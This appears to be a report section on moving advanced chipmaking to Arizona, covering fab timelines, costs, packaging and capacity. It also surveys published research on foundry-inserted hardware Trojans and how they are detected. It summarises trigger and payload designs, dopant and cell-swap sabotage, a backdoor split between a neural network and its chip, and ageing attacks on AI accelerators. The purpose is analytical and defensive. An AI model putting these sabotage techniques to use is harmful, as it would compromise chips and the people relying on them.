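In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers there to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan, and production began in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. The second fab has been slower and will take nearly five years even on its current schedule. TSMC first planned to open it in 2026, then in 2028, and in January 2026 moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers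 wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

The new date leaves little room for delay. TSMC finished the building in 2025 and expected to install equipment between July and September 2026, according to sources cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). Qualifying the production lines and raising output can then take up to a year. By July, Chen was reporting that the equipment would arrive in the fourth quarter instead. If the remaining work takes a full year, it would end in the fourth quarter of 2027, and another delay of a few months could push production into 2028. Equipment for the third fab is due in September 2027.

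Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach high volume. The fifth fab would then reach high volume between late 2029 and late 2031. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for starting production at the third to sixth fabs. But according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), construction was already scheduled to run past 2030 before TSMC added the latest $100 billion, so a date after 2030 seems more realistic for the last of these fabs.

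Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, has estimated that construction alone takes about 38 months for a fab in the United States and 19 months for one in Taiwan. Permits account for part of the difference. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2025 that the company had spent $35 million working with local officials to develop rules for a kind of building that Phoenix had never regulated.

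### What the first fab has achieved

Production quality has caused less trouble than construction. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that defect density in Arizona was "almost equal to Taiwan". The site lost about NT$14 billion in 2024 and made its first quarterly profit in early 2025. Profit fell almost to zero in the third quarter. The journalist Tim Culpan reported that a power failure at the fab's gas supplier had stopped production in September and ruined thousands of wafers. Chen reported that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026.

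Much of TSMC's Arizona output goes into phones and other consumer devices. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar. A wafer holds roughly 600 dies of 1 square centimetre, of which about 550 might work, so 100 million such chips a year would take about 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would together process more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. Apple could therefore be using more than half of the first fab's capacity, though some of its chips are smaller and need fewer wafers.

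The site can also make AI chips. In October 2025 NVIDIA showed the first wafer of Blackwell GPUs made there. AMD (2026) has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors, which are CPUs rather than accelerators, on Arizona-made silicon. It plans to make the sixth generation there at 2 nanometres and later products on A14, but has given no dates.

New processes have so far taken four to five years to reach Arizona. TSMC began 5-nanometre production in Taiwan in 2020 and 3-nanometre production in late 2022, so the second Arizona fab will open nearly five years behind Taiwan. The delay matters less for accelerators, which move to new processes later than phone chips do. The second fab could make NVIDIA's Rubin from late 2027, though NVIDIA will probably be selling a newer GPU by then.

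### The cost gap

TSMC reports the cost of its foreign fabs as a reduction in its company-wide gross margin. In October 2025 it lowered its estimate of that year's reduction to one to two percentage points, from an earlier two to three, and attributed the change to its larger overall scale, according to a transcript from Fintool, a financial-data service. It left its forecast for later years unchanged.

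The gap at the foreign fabs themselves must be much larger. If they bring in a share s of revenue, and their gross margin is g points below Taiwan's, the company's margin falls by

s × g

If s is 10%, a fall of two points means that foreign margins are 20 points lower than Taiwan's. If the margin in Taiwan is 68%, wafers that sell for $100 cost $32 to make there and $52 abroad, or about 60% more.

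Outside estimates vary widely:

| Estimate | Extra cost in the United States | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, a research firm, 2025 | Less than 10% | Processing a wafer at TSMC |
| Lisa Su of AMD, 2025 | 5% to 20% | The price a customer pays |
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2020 | About 30% | Building and running a fab for ten years, after subsidies |
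| Morris Chang, 2022 | About 50% | TSMC's experience at an older American plant |

TechInsights gets a low figure because equipment makes up more than two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, and a machine costs about the same in Phoenix as in Tainan. Labour makes up less than 2%, so higher American wages matter much more during construction than afterwards. The 2020 study included construction and attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to larger subsidies from other governments. The CHIPS Act and the 35% tax credit should have closed much of that part of the gap.

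A 10% cost difference would explain very little of TSMC's own figure. In the example above, it would raise the cost of $100 of wafers from $32 to about $35 and reduce the company's margin by only 0.3 points. Most of the reduction probably comes from new fabs, where TSMC pays for staff and equipment before they produce much, and from its less advanced plants in Japan and Germany. These costs should fall as each fab produces more. TSMC still expects the overall reduction to grow, presumably because it will be starting more fabs at once.

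Supplies also add to the cost. Taiwan's fabs have chemical plants nearby, but Wei said in 2025 that buying sulphuric acid in the United States cost more than shipping it across the Pacific and trucking it from Los Angeles. A larger site should attract more suppliers. In January 2026 TSMC bought a second plot nearby, and Wei said that a cluster of fabs there would improve productivity and lower costs.

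Even at the highest of these estimates, production in Arizona would add little to the price of an accelerator. If the wafer cost of a large die is about $700, as in the earlier yield example, a GPU with two of them contains $1,400 of processed silicon. A 60% increase would add $840, less than 3% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Buyers therefore have more reason to worry about when the Arizona plants can deliver than about their prices.

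### The packaging gap

Accelerators made from Arizona wafers still depend on Taiwan, because TSMC has no packaging plant in the United States. The Blackwell dies that NVIDIA showed in 2025 had to go to Taiwan for TSMC to mount them beside their memory. Sending wafers by air adds a few days and little cost. During a blockade, though, the wafers would be stuck in Arizona with nobody nearby to package them in volume.

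Amkor plans to fill part of this gap. In October 2025 it broke ground on a $7 billion campus in Peoria, near TSMC's fabs, and it expects to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Amkor has to buy equipment years before it earns the money back, and a long contract makes TSMC less likely to take the work away once its own plants open. Apple has said it will be the Peoria campus's first and largest customer, so accelerators will have to share the campus with phone chips.

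TSMC also began early construction in Phoenix in 2026 on the first of two packaging facilities of its own. Electronics360 reported that both would open by 2028, but TSMC's later target for the first is 2029. Neither TSMC nor Amkor has announced how many CoWoS wafers its Arizona lines will process.

Any figure for future packaging in Arizona is therefore a guess. TSMC's converted display factory in Tainan may process 40,000 wafers a month, which suggests what one large plant can do. If Arizona reaches 10,000 to 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and the world total is 350,000, Arizona could finish 3% to 6% of the world's accelerators that year. If it reaches 50,000 to 100,000 by the end of 2030 and the world total is 500,000, its share could be 10% to 20%. These world totals include equivalent methods such as Intel's EMIB. Intel's plant in New Mexico would add to the American share.

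If Intel's plants and Amkor's in South Korea together packaged another 40,000 wafers a month in 2028 and 60,000 in 2030, about 14% to 17% of packaging would be done outside Taiwan in 2028 and 22% to 32% in 2030. The 2030 figures depend on TSMC opening its Arizona plants on time.

An AI chip finished in the United States could still contain foreign parts. SK Hynix plans to start packaging HBM in Indiana in 2028, but the memory chips in those stacks will come mainly from South Korea.

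### Other sites

| Site | Process | Volume production | Planned wafers a month | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, Intel's rival to 2 nm | Since 2025 | No firm figure | Mostly Intel itself |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Planned for 2024, then postponed to 2026 | No firm figure | Tesla |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Planned for 2027 | Small at first | Few announced |
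| TSMC, Kumamoto, first fab | 12 to 28 nm | Since late 2024 | 55,000 | Sony, Denso |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | Planned for 2028 | 15,000 | Not announced |
| TSMC, Dresden | 12 to 28 nm | Planned for 2027 | 40,000 | Bosch, Infineon, NXP |

Only some of these plants could make accelerators to replace those made in Taiwan. Dresden and the first Kumamoto fab use processes that are too old. The second Kumamoto fab will be useful, but it is smaller than either of TSMC's first two fabs in Arizona.

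A foundry also needs customers. Samsung announced its Texas fab in 2021, then slowed construction when it struggled to find buyers, and changed the planned process from 4 to 2 nanometres. The fab did not get a major order until July 2025, when Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung by the end of 2033. Rapidus has a harder task, since it has never made chips in volume and has to find customers while it learns how.

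Intel is the furthest along, and the US government has owned about a tenth of it since 2025. But Wei estimates that switching foundries takes three to five years, so an AI company that chose Intel today might not have large numbers of chips until about 2030. Companies that started earlier will get their chips sooner, and the shortage at TSMC gives them a strong reason to try switching.

### How much could be outside Taiwan by 2028 and 2030

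In January, an analyst asked Wei when Arizona would reach its planned 30% of TSMC's newest capacity, and Wei gave no date. The table below gives estimates of how much production at all nodes of 5 nanometres and below could move by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2030.

The estimate assumes that each Arizona fab processes 25,000 wafers a month when full. In the slow case for 2028, the second fab is partly full and the third has not started. In the fast case, the second is full and the third is making its first 10,000 wafers a month. For 2030, the slow case has three full fabs and a fourth starting, and the fast case has all six full. As 2-nanometre production nearly triples from about 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, TSMC's capacity in Taiwan grows to 570,000 in 2028. That capacity reaches 750,000 in 2030. The figures for TSMC's rivals are guesses because their capacity is not public.

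| Leading-edge wafers a month | 2028, slow | 2028, fast | 2030, slow | 2030, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 40,000 | 60,000 | 85,000 | 150,000 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | 0 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Samsung, Intel and Rapidus | 120,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| TSMC, Taiwan | 570,000 | 570,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| **Share of TSMC's capacity outside Taiwan** | 7% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
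| **Share of all capacity outside Taiwan** | 22% | 25% | 27% | 32% |

For AI, the share of TSMC's own capacity that is abroad is the more useful of the two figures, because few accelerators come from Samsung or Intel. It rises slowly even in the fast case because TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the later Arizona fabs. If the third to sixth were twice as big as assumed, 26% of TSMC's capacity would be abroad in 2030 in the fast case.

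Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association were more optimistic in 2024, forecasting that Taiwan would have 47% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2032 and the United States 28%. Their forecast extends two years further and includes 7-nanometre chips. It also predates Intel's 2025 decision to cancel its planned German fab and much of the AI-driven expansion in Taiwan.

The American plants' small share of production could still matter a great deal in an emergency. At 29 good dies per wafer, a fab processing 25,000 wafers a month could make enough compute dies for about 360,000 Rubin GPUs, five times the December 2026 rate. Packaging would be the tighter limit, since 10,000 to 20,000 packaging wafers a month, with 15 large packages on each, would be enough for 150,000 to 300,000 GPUs. Demand will be much higher by 2028, and TSMC would have to take capacity away from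 Apple and others. The American plants could do very little before 2028, but from then on they could probably keep a reduced supply of accelerators going through a blockade of Taiwan, provided that memory kept arriving from South Korea.

### What would still depend on Taiwan

TSMC wants Arizona to become an independent cluster, but it develops its new processes in Taiwan. TSMC says the Arizona plan includes a research centre, though it has not said that it will develop whole new nodes there. If Taiwan were cut off, the Arizona plants could keep making the chips they already make, but later generations might arrive years late.

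Masks are a more immediate problem, since TSMC makes most of its own in Taiwan. A fab can reuse its existing masks for a long time, so production of current chips would be fairly safe. A new chip, or a correction to an old one, would need new masks from somewhere else. The United States has independent mask shops, but they would need time to match TSMC's most advanced patterns.

The Arizona fabs also need spare parts and skilled staff. Most of the critical machines come from Dutch, American and Japanese companies, which could supply Phoenix directly, but TSMC keeps much of its repair experience in Taiwan. In 2024 about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, according to *The New York Times*. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people, so it will have to train thousands of Americans, and newly trained engineers are slower to find the cause of an unfamiliar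 fault. Mark Liu's point that the fabs in Taiwan need constant help from abroad also applies, to a lesser degree, to the Arizona fabs if they lose access to Taiwan.

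## The case that a chip could be altered during manufacture

A fab in Arizona would help AI companies get through a blockade, but someone there could still change a customer's circuit while making the chip. American defence advisers have worried about such tampering for more than twenty years. In *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, warned that foreign fabrication could expose the military's most critical chips to sabotage, according to Defense Industry Daily. In 2017, the board found that the builders of most American weapons systems had made no effort to protect hardware components from cyberattack, according to CyberScoop's *DOD scientists say microchips in weapons can be hacked*.

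Hardware-security researchers make the same case for civilian chips. A designer sends a file to the foundry and gets back chips with billions of transistors, too many to check one by one. In between, the foundry's staff handle the file, the masks and the process settings. If one of them changes the circuit, the owner can't patch it like software. An owner who knows exactly what is wrong can sometimes work around it, for instance by turning off a bad component, but a well-made Trojan shows no signs that would prompt the owner to look for it.

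### Trigger and payload

A chip that misbehaved all the time would usually fail its first tests. Most hardware Trojans therefore have two parts, which *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) calls the trigger and the payload. The trigger monitors signals inside the chip and activates the payload only under a very rare condition. The payload then does the damage, for example by giving an ordinary program the powers of the operating system.

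If the condition is that one particular 64-bit number appears at one place in the chip, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need almost 600 years on average to hit it. An attacker who knows the number can send it immediately.

More elaborate triggers are harder to set off by accident, but they usually need more circuitry, which makes them easier to find in an image of the chip or in measurements of its power use. Much of the research since 2013 has been about getting the same effect from fewer changes.

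### Changing the doping

Chipmakers dope silicon, adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts. Some elements make a region n-type, where negative charges carry the current, and others make it p-type, where the current behaves as if positive charges carried it. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, an extended version of a 2013 paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by changing only the type of doping in a few places, leaving all the wires where they were.

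Their simplest example is an inverter, a gate that outputs 1 when its input is 0 and 0 when its input is 1. One of its two transistors connects the output to the power supply, and the other connects it to ground. Putting n-type doping where the first transistor should be p-type creates a permanent connection to the supply. The opposite change at one contact of the second transistor disconnects the output from ground. With both changes, the gate always outputs 1.

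Becker and colleagues used this method on a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. The generator holds two secret 128-bit values, a key K and a counter c, and encrypts the counter with the AES cipher to produce each random number r:

r = AES(K, c)

The attack fixes every bit of K, and all but n bits of c, at values the attacker has chosen. The output then has 2ⁿ possible values instead of 2¹²⁸. At n = 32 that is about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. The attacker would have to change four transistors in each of 224 one-bit storage circuits, or about 900 transistors.

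The altered generator passes its tests. AES scrambles even very similar inputs thoroughly, so the numbers still look random, and at n = 32 they passed every test in NIST's suite for random-number generators. Intel's design also tests itself each time it starts, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. An attacker can simulate different fixed values until one gives the right checksum, which takes a few billion attempts. The factory has to rely on this self-test too, because Intel left out the usual test connections, which could have exposed secrets.

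This Trojan has no trigger, but it can still escape notice because nobody can tell a weak random number from a strong one by looking at it. Yang and colleagues point out that changing the doping can only affect existing gates, which makes it a poor way to build a complicated trigger. Becker and colleagues worked from published descriptions of Intel's random number generator and tested their version by simulation, without altering any Intel chips.

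### A trigger that stores charge

Yang and colleagues built a trigger from a few transistors and two capacitors, which store electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches from 0 to 1, the smaller capacitor passes some charge to the larger one. This charge leaks away continuously. If the wire seldom switches, the larger capacitor stays almost empty, but many switches in quick succession raise its voltage past a threshold, which activates the payload.

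Each switch raises the voltage V on the larger capacitor by

ΔV = C₁ × (S − V) / (C₁ + C₂)

where S is the supply voltage, C₁ is the capacitance of the smaller capacitor and C₂ that of the larger. If C₂ is nine times C₁, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap between V and S. Ignoring leakage, V passes half the supply voltage after seven switches, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 0.52.

The attacker looks for a wire that normal software rarely uses but a special program can switch rapidly, for example by repeating an unusual kind of division. The payload changes the bit that records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system. Anyone who can run a program on the machine can then take full control of it. When the switching stops, the charge leaks away within a few microseconds and the trigger resets.

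Standard simulators can't fully model a circuit that is partly analogue and partly digital, so Yang and colleagues put the Trojan into an open-source processor, the OR1200, and had the chip made on a 65-nanometre process. The attack worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and the ordinary benchmark programs they ran did not set it off. On average, the wire had to switch between 7 and 14 times to trigger the attack, depending on the version and the speed. One version failed in two of the chips when the wire switched too slowly.

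The Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip. Its analogue trigger was about as large as one or two logic cells, while a purely digital circuit that did the same job needed 91. The trigger delayed the signal on the wire by 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds.

Of the published designs described here, this one gives the best evidence that a foundry attack would work in practice, because it ran on manufactured silicon. The 65-nanometre process was old even in 2016, but its age may not weaken the evidence much. The insulation in 65-nanometre transistors leaks a lot of charge, which made the trigger harder to build, and later processes use better insulation. A more serious limitation is that the chip covered only 2.1 square millimetres, while a large accelerator die covers about 800. The researchers also knew their own design thoroughly, whereas an attacker working only from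 the layout would have to find out which wires to use.

### Swapping a cell for its inverse

Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small circuits such as gates. The foundry usually supplies the library of cells. Dorschel and colleagues looked for pairs of cells that do different things but have the same width and nearly the same pattern of connections. Most of the closest pairs were logical opposites, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they match. An attacker can replace one cell with the other in the layout file without moving any wires, and some of these pairs look the same even under an electron microscope.

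Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core that uses the RISC-V instruction set. Before the core carries out a sensitive instruction, a small circuit checks whether the program has permission. In the 65-nanometre layout, three swaps between XNOR and XOR cells made the check always grant permission. In the 28-nanometre layout, two swaps between inverters and buffers (cells that pass a signal on unchanged) had the same effect. Any program could then read secret keys from protected memory or bypass secure boot, the start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next.

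The researchers completed both layouts but did not have the altered chips made. Their Trojan is also much easier to detect by running the chip than by looking at it. It has no trigger, so a routine test of the privilege check would probably expose it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a trigger would need far more swaps and more skill.

NVIDIA's GPUs contain RISC-V control processors too, so an attacker could in principle look for a similar check in an accelerator. But NVIDIA designs those cores itself and does not publish the designs, whereas anyone can study Ibex.

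### Attacks aimed at AI hardware

Researchers have also designed Trojans for AI chips. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between a neural network and the chip that runs it. They adjusted one to three of the network's neurons to give an unusually high output whenever an image contained a certain small square. A circuit on the chip checks a few bits of those outputs. When the outputs are high enough, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

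Someone who inspects only the network finds no backdoor, because without the altered chip it still classifies marked images correctly. Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Without the altered chip, at most 0.6% of marked images were classified as the attacker's class. With the chip, the one-neuron version of the attack succeeded every time and the three-neuron version succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than three percentage points.

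The extra circuit added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. It changed power use by as much as 3.4% in one very small accelerator, but by about 0.05% or less in the two larger ones. These figures come from design software for a 45-nanometre process. The researchers made no chips and ran no hardware tests that might have found the Trojan. They argued that normal manufacturing variations would hide such a small circuit.

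Amgain and colleagues studied specialised chips for small devices and explicitly excluded commercial GPUs. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the hardware and can also change the customer's neural network before installing it. A chipmaker doesn't have that chance when a developer loads its own model onto GPUs. On a general-purpose accelerator, the attacker would also have to control the software that assigns work to circuits, so that the adjusted neurons ran on the altered part of the chip. That would be much harder to do to a large AI company than to a maker of cameras or sensors.

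*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes an attack that makes arithmetic circuits wear out early and needs no access to the model. Swapping an adder's inputs leaves the sum unchanged but changes which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress, and stressed transistors gradually switch more slowly. Three inputs can be connected to an adder in six ways, and the attacker chooses the one that puts the most stress on the slowest route through the multiplier. Eventually some results arrive after the clock deadline, and the chip continues computing with wrong values.

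In simulations of 8-bit multipliers on a 22-nanometre process, the longest delay after four years was 29% longer under the attack than under normal ageing in one type of multiplier, and 48% longer in another. With errors at the simulated rates, image classifiers lost an average of 51 percentage points of accuracy, and BERT, a small language model by current standards, lost about 14. The largest loss in any test was 64 points.

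Accuracy stayed steady at first because designers allow spare time in each clock cycle for ageing. An operator who noticed errors could run the chips more slowly and would probably get correct results again. Many operators would replace their accelerators within a few years anyway. But chips from the same masks would age similarly, so a large fleet could become unreliable at about the same time. Its owner would need thousands of replacements from a foundry with no spare capacity.

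In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) ran their Trojan on a physical chip, but it was an FPGA, which the owner can reprogram. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a neural network into a circuit for an FPGA. The attacker alters the compiler so that it adds a counter to the circuit's last layer. After a set number of images, the circuit starts to change the scores, either permanently or once every so many images.

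Ahmed and colleagues set the counter to trigger at five. In the most damaging version, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both sets have ten classes, so the accelerator did no better than guessing. FINN's own checks missed the change because they test one input at a time and reset the circuit after each, so the counter never reaches five. Running a few dozen test images on the finished board would have revealed the problem, though an attacker could choose a much higher number.

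This shows that ordinary verification can miss a Trojan with a delayed trigger. It is weaker evidence about foundries, because the attacker inserts the Trojan through software and the owner can remove it by loading a clean circuit.

| Work | Target | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Random-number generator based on Intel's | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues | OR1200 processor, 65 nm | Ten manufactured chips |
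| Dorschel and colleagues | Ibex processor, 65 nm and 28 nm | Completed layouts and simulation |
| Amgain and colleagues | Small image-recognition accelerators, 45 nm | Neural networks in software; circuit estimates from design tools |
| *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* | Multipliers for AI accelerators, 22 nm | Simulation |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Two image-recognition accelerators | A reprogrammable chip on a PYNQ-Z1 board |

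None of these researchers altered a commercial data-centre GPU, and none of them worked on a leading-edge node.

### Access, knowledge and a single attempt

In 2007 Cohen, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does studies for the Pentagon, told the House Armed Services Committee that a saboteur would need, among other things, an opportunity and confidence of success. Confidence meant being able to hit the right target and avoid detection (Cohen, 2007). Cohen said the institute had identified plausible cases in which the threat to chips was real, but could not describe them in public. Sceptics doubt that an attacker at a leading-edge foundry could meet Cohen's conditions.

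Tampering may be easier to arrange than many published designs suggest, since they assume that the whole foundry is malicious. The cell swap requires only one person who can change the layout file, such as an employee or somebody who has broken into the website where customers submit designs. Changing the doping or adding an analogue circuit is harder, because the attacker has to prepare new shapes for the masks and get them past colleagues.

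Finding the right place to make the change is harder, because a layout file contains shapes, with no labels to show which flip-flop holds the privilege bit. Yang and colleagues say that foundries and design houses already have tools that convert a layout back into a list of gates and connections. An attacker can simulate that circuit, run test programs on it and see which parts change when the processor enters its privileged mode. The team found its target flip-flop this way, without using any meaningful names.

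However, they did this on a small processor with a public specification. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, and its detailed design is secret. An attacker could narrow the search by looking for one of the GPU's small control processors instead of trying to understand the whole chip. Stolen design files or an accomplice at the designer would help even more. Without such help, the difficulty of understanding the design is probably the best practical objection to an attack by a foundry employee alone.

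The attacker also gets only one attempt with each set of masks, whereas someone writing a software attack can test and correct it many times before using it. A leading-edge mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, and the chips take months to make. A Trojan that doesn't work wastes the attempt, and if it stops the chip from working, the designer's engineers will find it.

The results from A2 suggest that simulation can replace much of this trial and error. At the fastest speed tested, simulations predicted that one version of the trigger would fire after 7 switches and the other after 14. The manufactured chips needed 7.4 and 12.6 on average. The simulations were much less accurate in predicting how long the trigger would stay active, giving about four times the measured value for one version. An attacker who allowed for errors of that size could still have made a working Trojan. Designers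 often order revised masks to correct their own mistakes, which would give an attacker another chance. The cell swap carries less technical risk because it uses cells that the foundry has already tested.

### What a foundry would risk

Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* on the research behind A2 notes that the research assumes foundries can be malicious, but a foundry has strong commercial reasons not to be. TSMC depends on its customers' trust, and it sold roughly $43 billion of wafers in the third quarter of 2026. If tampering had a 1% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost TSMC half a year's sales at that rate (about $86 billion), the expected loss would be about $860 million. The probability and the size of the loss are only illustrative, but it's hard to think of a commercial gain that would justify the risk.

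TSMC's dominance weakens this deterrent a little. Customers need years to move to another foundry, so TSMC might not lose many orders at first, even after a serious scandal. If a Trojan were discovered, TSMC could also say it was a mistake, since two wrong cells or a wrongly doped region could be accidental, though this would be less convincing if the change disabled a privilege check.

A better reply to the commercial argument is that someone other than the company may decide to alter a chip. A government could put pressure on a foundry, or an intelligence service could recruit one of its engineers. Neither would bear the loss if TSMC's customers left, and the engineer might be acting for money or under threat. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. That is consistent with foundries having little reason to attempt one, but it is weaker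 evidence of what a state might do.

The commercial argument and the difficulty of finding the target are more convincing together than separately. TSMC has the staff to analyse a customer's GPU, but it also has a great deal to lose. A single recruited engineer would risk less but would struggle to find the right cells to alter. An intelligence service could get around both problems by also recruiting someone at the chip's designer or stealing the design files.

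## Whether altered silicon can be detected or prevented

A company worried about tampering can check its design before sending it out, test and measure the chips that come back, or cut some of them open. It can also make the layout harder to alter. Researchers have shown that each method works to some degree, mostly on small chips and older processes. There is much less evidence about chips as large and dense as an AI accelerator.

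### Checking the design files

Software can search a chip design for Trojans (malicious circuits) before manufacture. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to predict whether a wire belongs to a Trojan from the gates around it. On 16 benchmark circuits, it caught an average of 98.5% of the Trojan wires and passed 98.1% of the clean ones.

On a chip with a billion clean wires, that rate would produce 19 million false alarms. The average is a little misleading because half of the benchmarks are versions of one tiny circuit. On the other eight, the software passed about 99.94% of clean wires, which would still produce about 600,000 false alarms per billion.

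AI can also write tests for a design. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), language models examined one module of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA. The module receives configuration commands and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. The AI-written tests sent it 31 commands without proof of privilege, and it forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the accelerator. The module lacks a privilege check, which a designer could add elsewhere in the system. This flaw is not a Trojan, but a similar search might find a weakness that somebody added on purpose.

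Design checks are most useful against bought-in circuit blocks and dishonest designers, whom Rekhi and colleagues ranked as more dangerous than the manufacturer. These checks can't find a change made at the foundry, because engineers check the design file before the change is made. Finding such a change requires examining the finished chips.

### Testing and measuring finished chips

Routine functional tests check for defects such as broken wires, so they seldom set off a Trojan's trigger. Researchers have therefore tried to produce the rare conditions that might set one off.

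*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate test programs for buyers who don't have the chip's design. The researchers simulated ordinary programs on an open-source processor and listed the internal events that seldom happened, such as an unusual combination of memory faults. A language model then wrote about 500 small programs to cause these events. On two other open-source processors, the programs set off more than 80% of the rarest events.

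A trigger could still depend on one of the remaining events, or on several at once. The tester must also notice what the payload does, which may be hard if it only leaks a key. A buyer could not easily use this method on an NVIDIA GPU because no open-source design resembles one closely enough, though NVIDIA could use it because it has the GPU's design.

Another approach is to measure power use and timing. Extra circuits draw a little power and slow some signals down, so engineers compare each chip with a golden reference, a chip or design file that they know is clean. The trouble is that normal chips also differ from each other. Suppose their power use varies with a standard deviation of 5%, and a Trojan adds 0.05%, as in the larger accelerators that Amgain and colleagues modelled. The average over n chips has a standard error of

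5% / √n

To reduce this to half of the Trojan's effect, engineers would have to measure 40,000 chips. Activating and measuring one small region at a time works better, because the Trojan then accounts for a larger share of the power.

It is also hard to find a golden chip, because if somebody altered the mask, every chip has the same Trojan, including the one chosen as the reference. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the need for a golden chip impractical when the foundry itself is under suspicion. Engineers can partly solve this by measuring a few chips and then taking them apart under a microscope. If those chips are clean, their measurements can serve as the reference for the rest. Measurements are most useful when an attacker has altered only some of the chips, since those may stand out from the others.

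Designers can also build sensors into the chip, such as ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose frequency shifts when nearby circuitry draws power. But the foundry makes the sensors too, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that an attacker there could alter them to miss the Trojan.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

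An electron microscope can show a chip's individual cells, but exposing them destroys the chip. In the best public test of this method, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues examined four chips, made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres, for which they had the layout files.

The researchers worked from the back of the chip to avoid removing the wiring layer by layer. A milling machine took off most of the silicon and a chemical dissolved the rest, which left the undersides of the cells visible. A microscope then took thousands of pictures (4,225 for the 65-nanometre chip), and software joined them together and lined them up with the chip's layout.

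The software looked for two kinds of change. Chip layouts contain filler cells, which occupy empty space and do no computing. Filler cells have no vias, the small vertical connections that join transistors to the wiring, so a via there suggests that somebody has added a logic cell. The software also compared the picture of each logic cell in the layout with that of another cell of the same type.

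The researchers couldn't add Trojans to chips they already had, so one team altered the layout files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch between layout and chip. In each chip's layout, the team added four cells and replaced six, all at random positions. The other team then had to find the changes without being told where they were.

| Process | Logic and filler cells | Area examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
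|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. They missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. On a 28-nanometre chip, a hair or a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The team expected a clean room, a better microscope and better software to improve the results.

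### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues improved these results by reanalysing the same pictures with better software, using only the positions of the vias. They lined up 50 pictures of each type of cell and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. Their software then flagged any cell that matched another type better than the one named in the layout.

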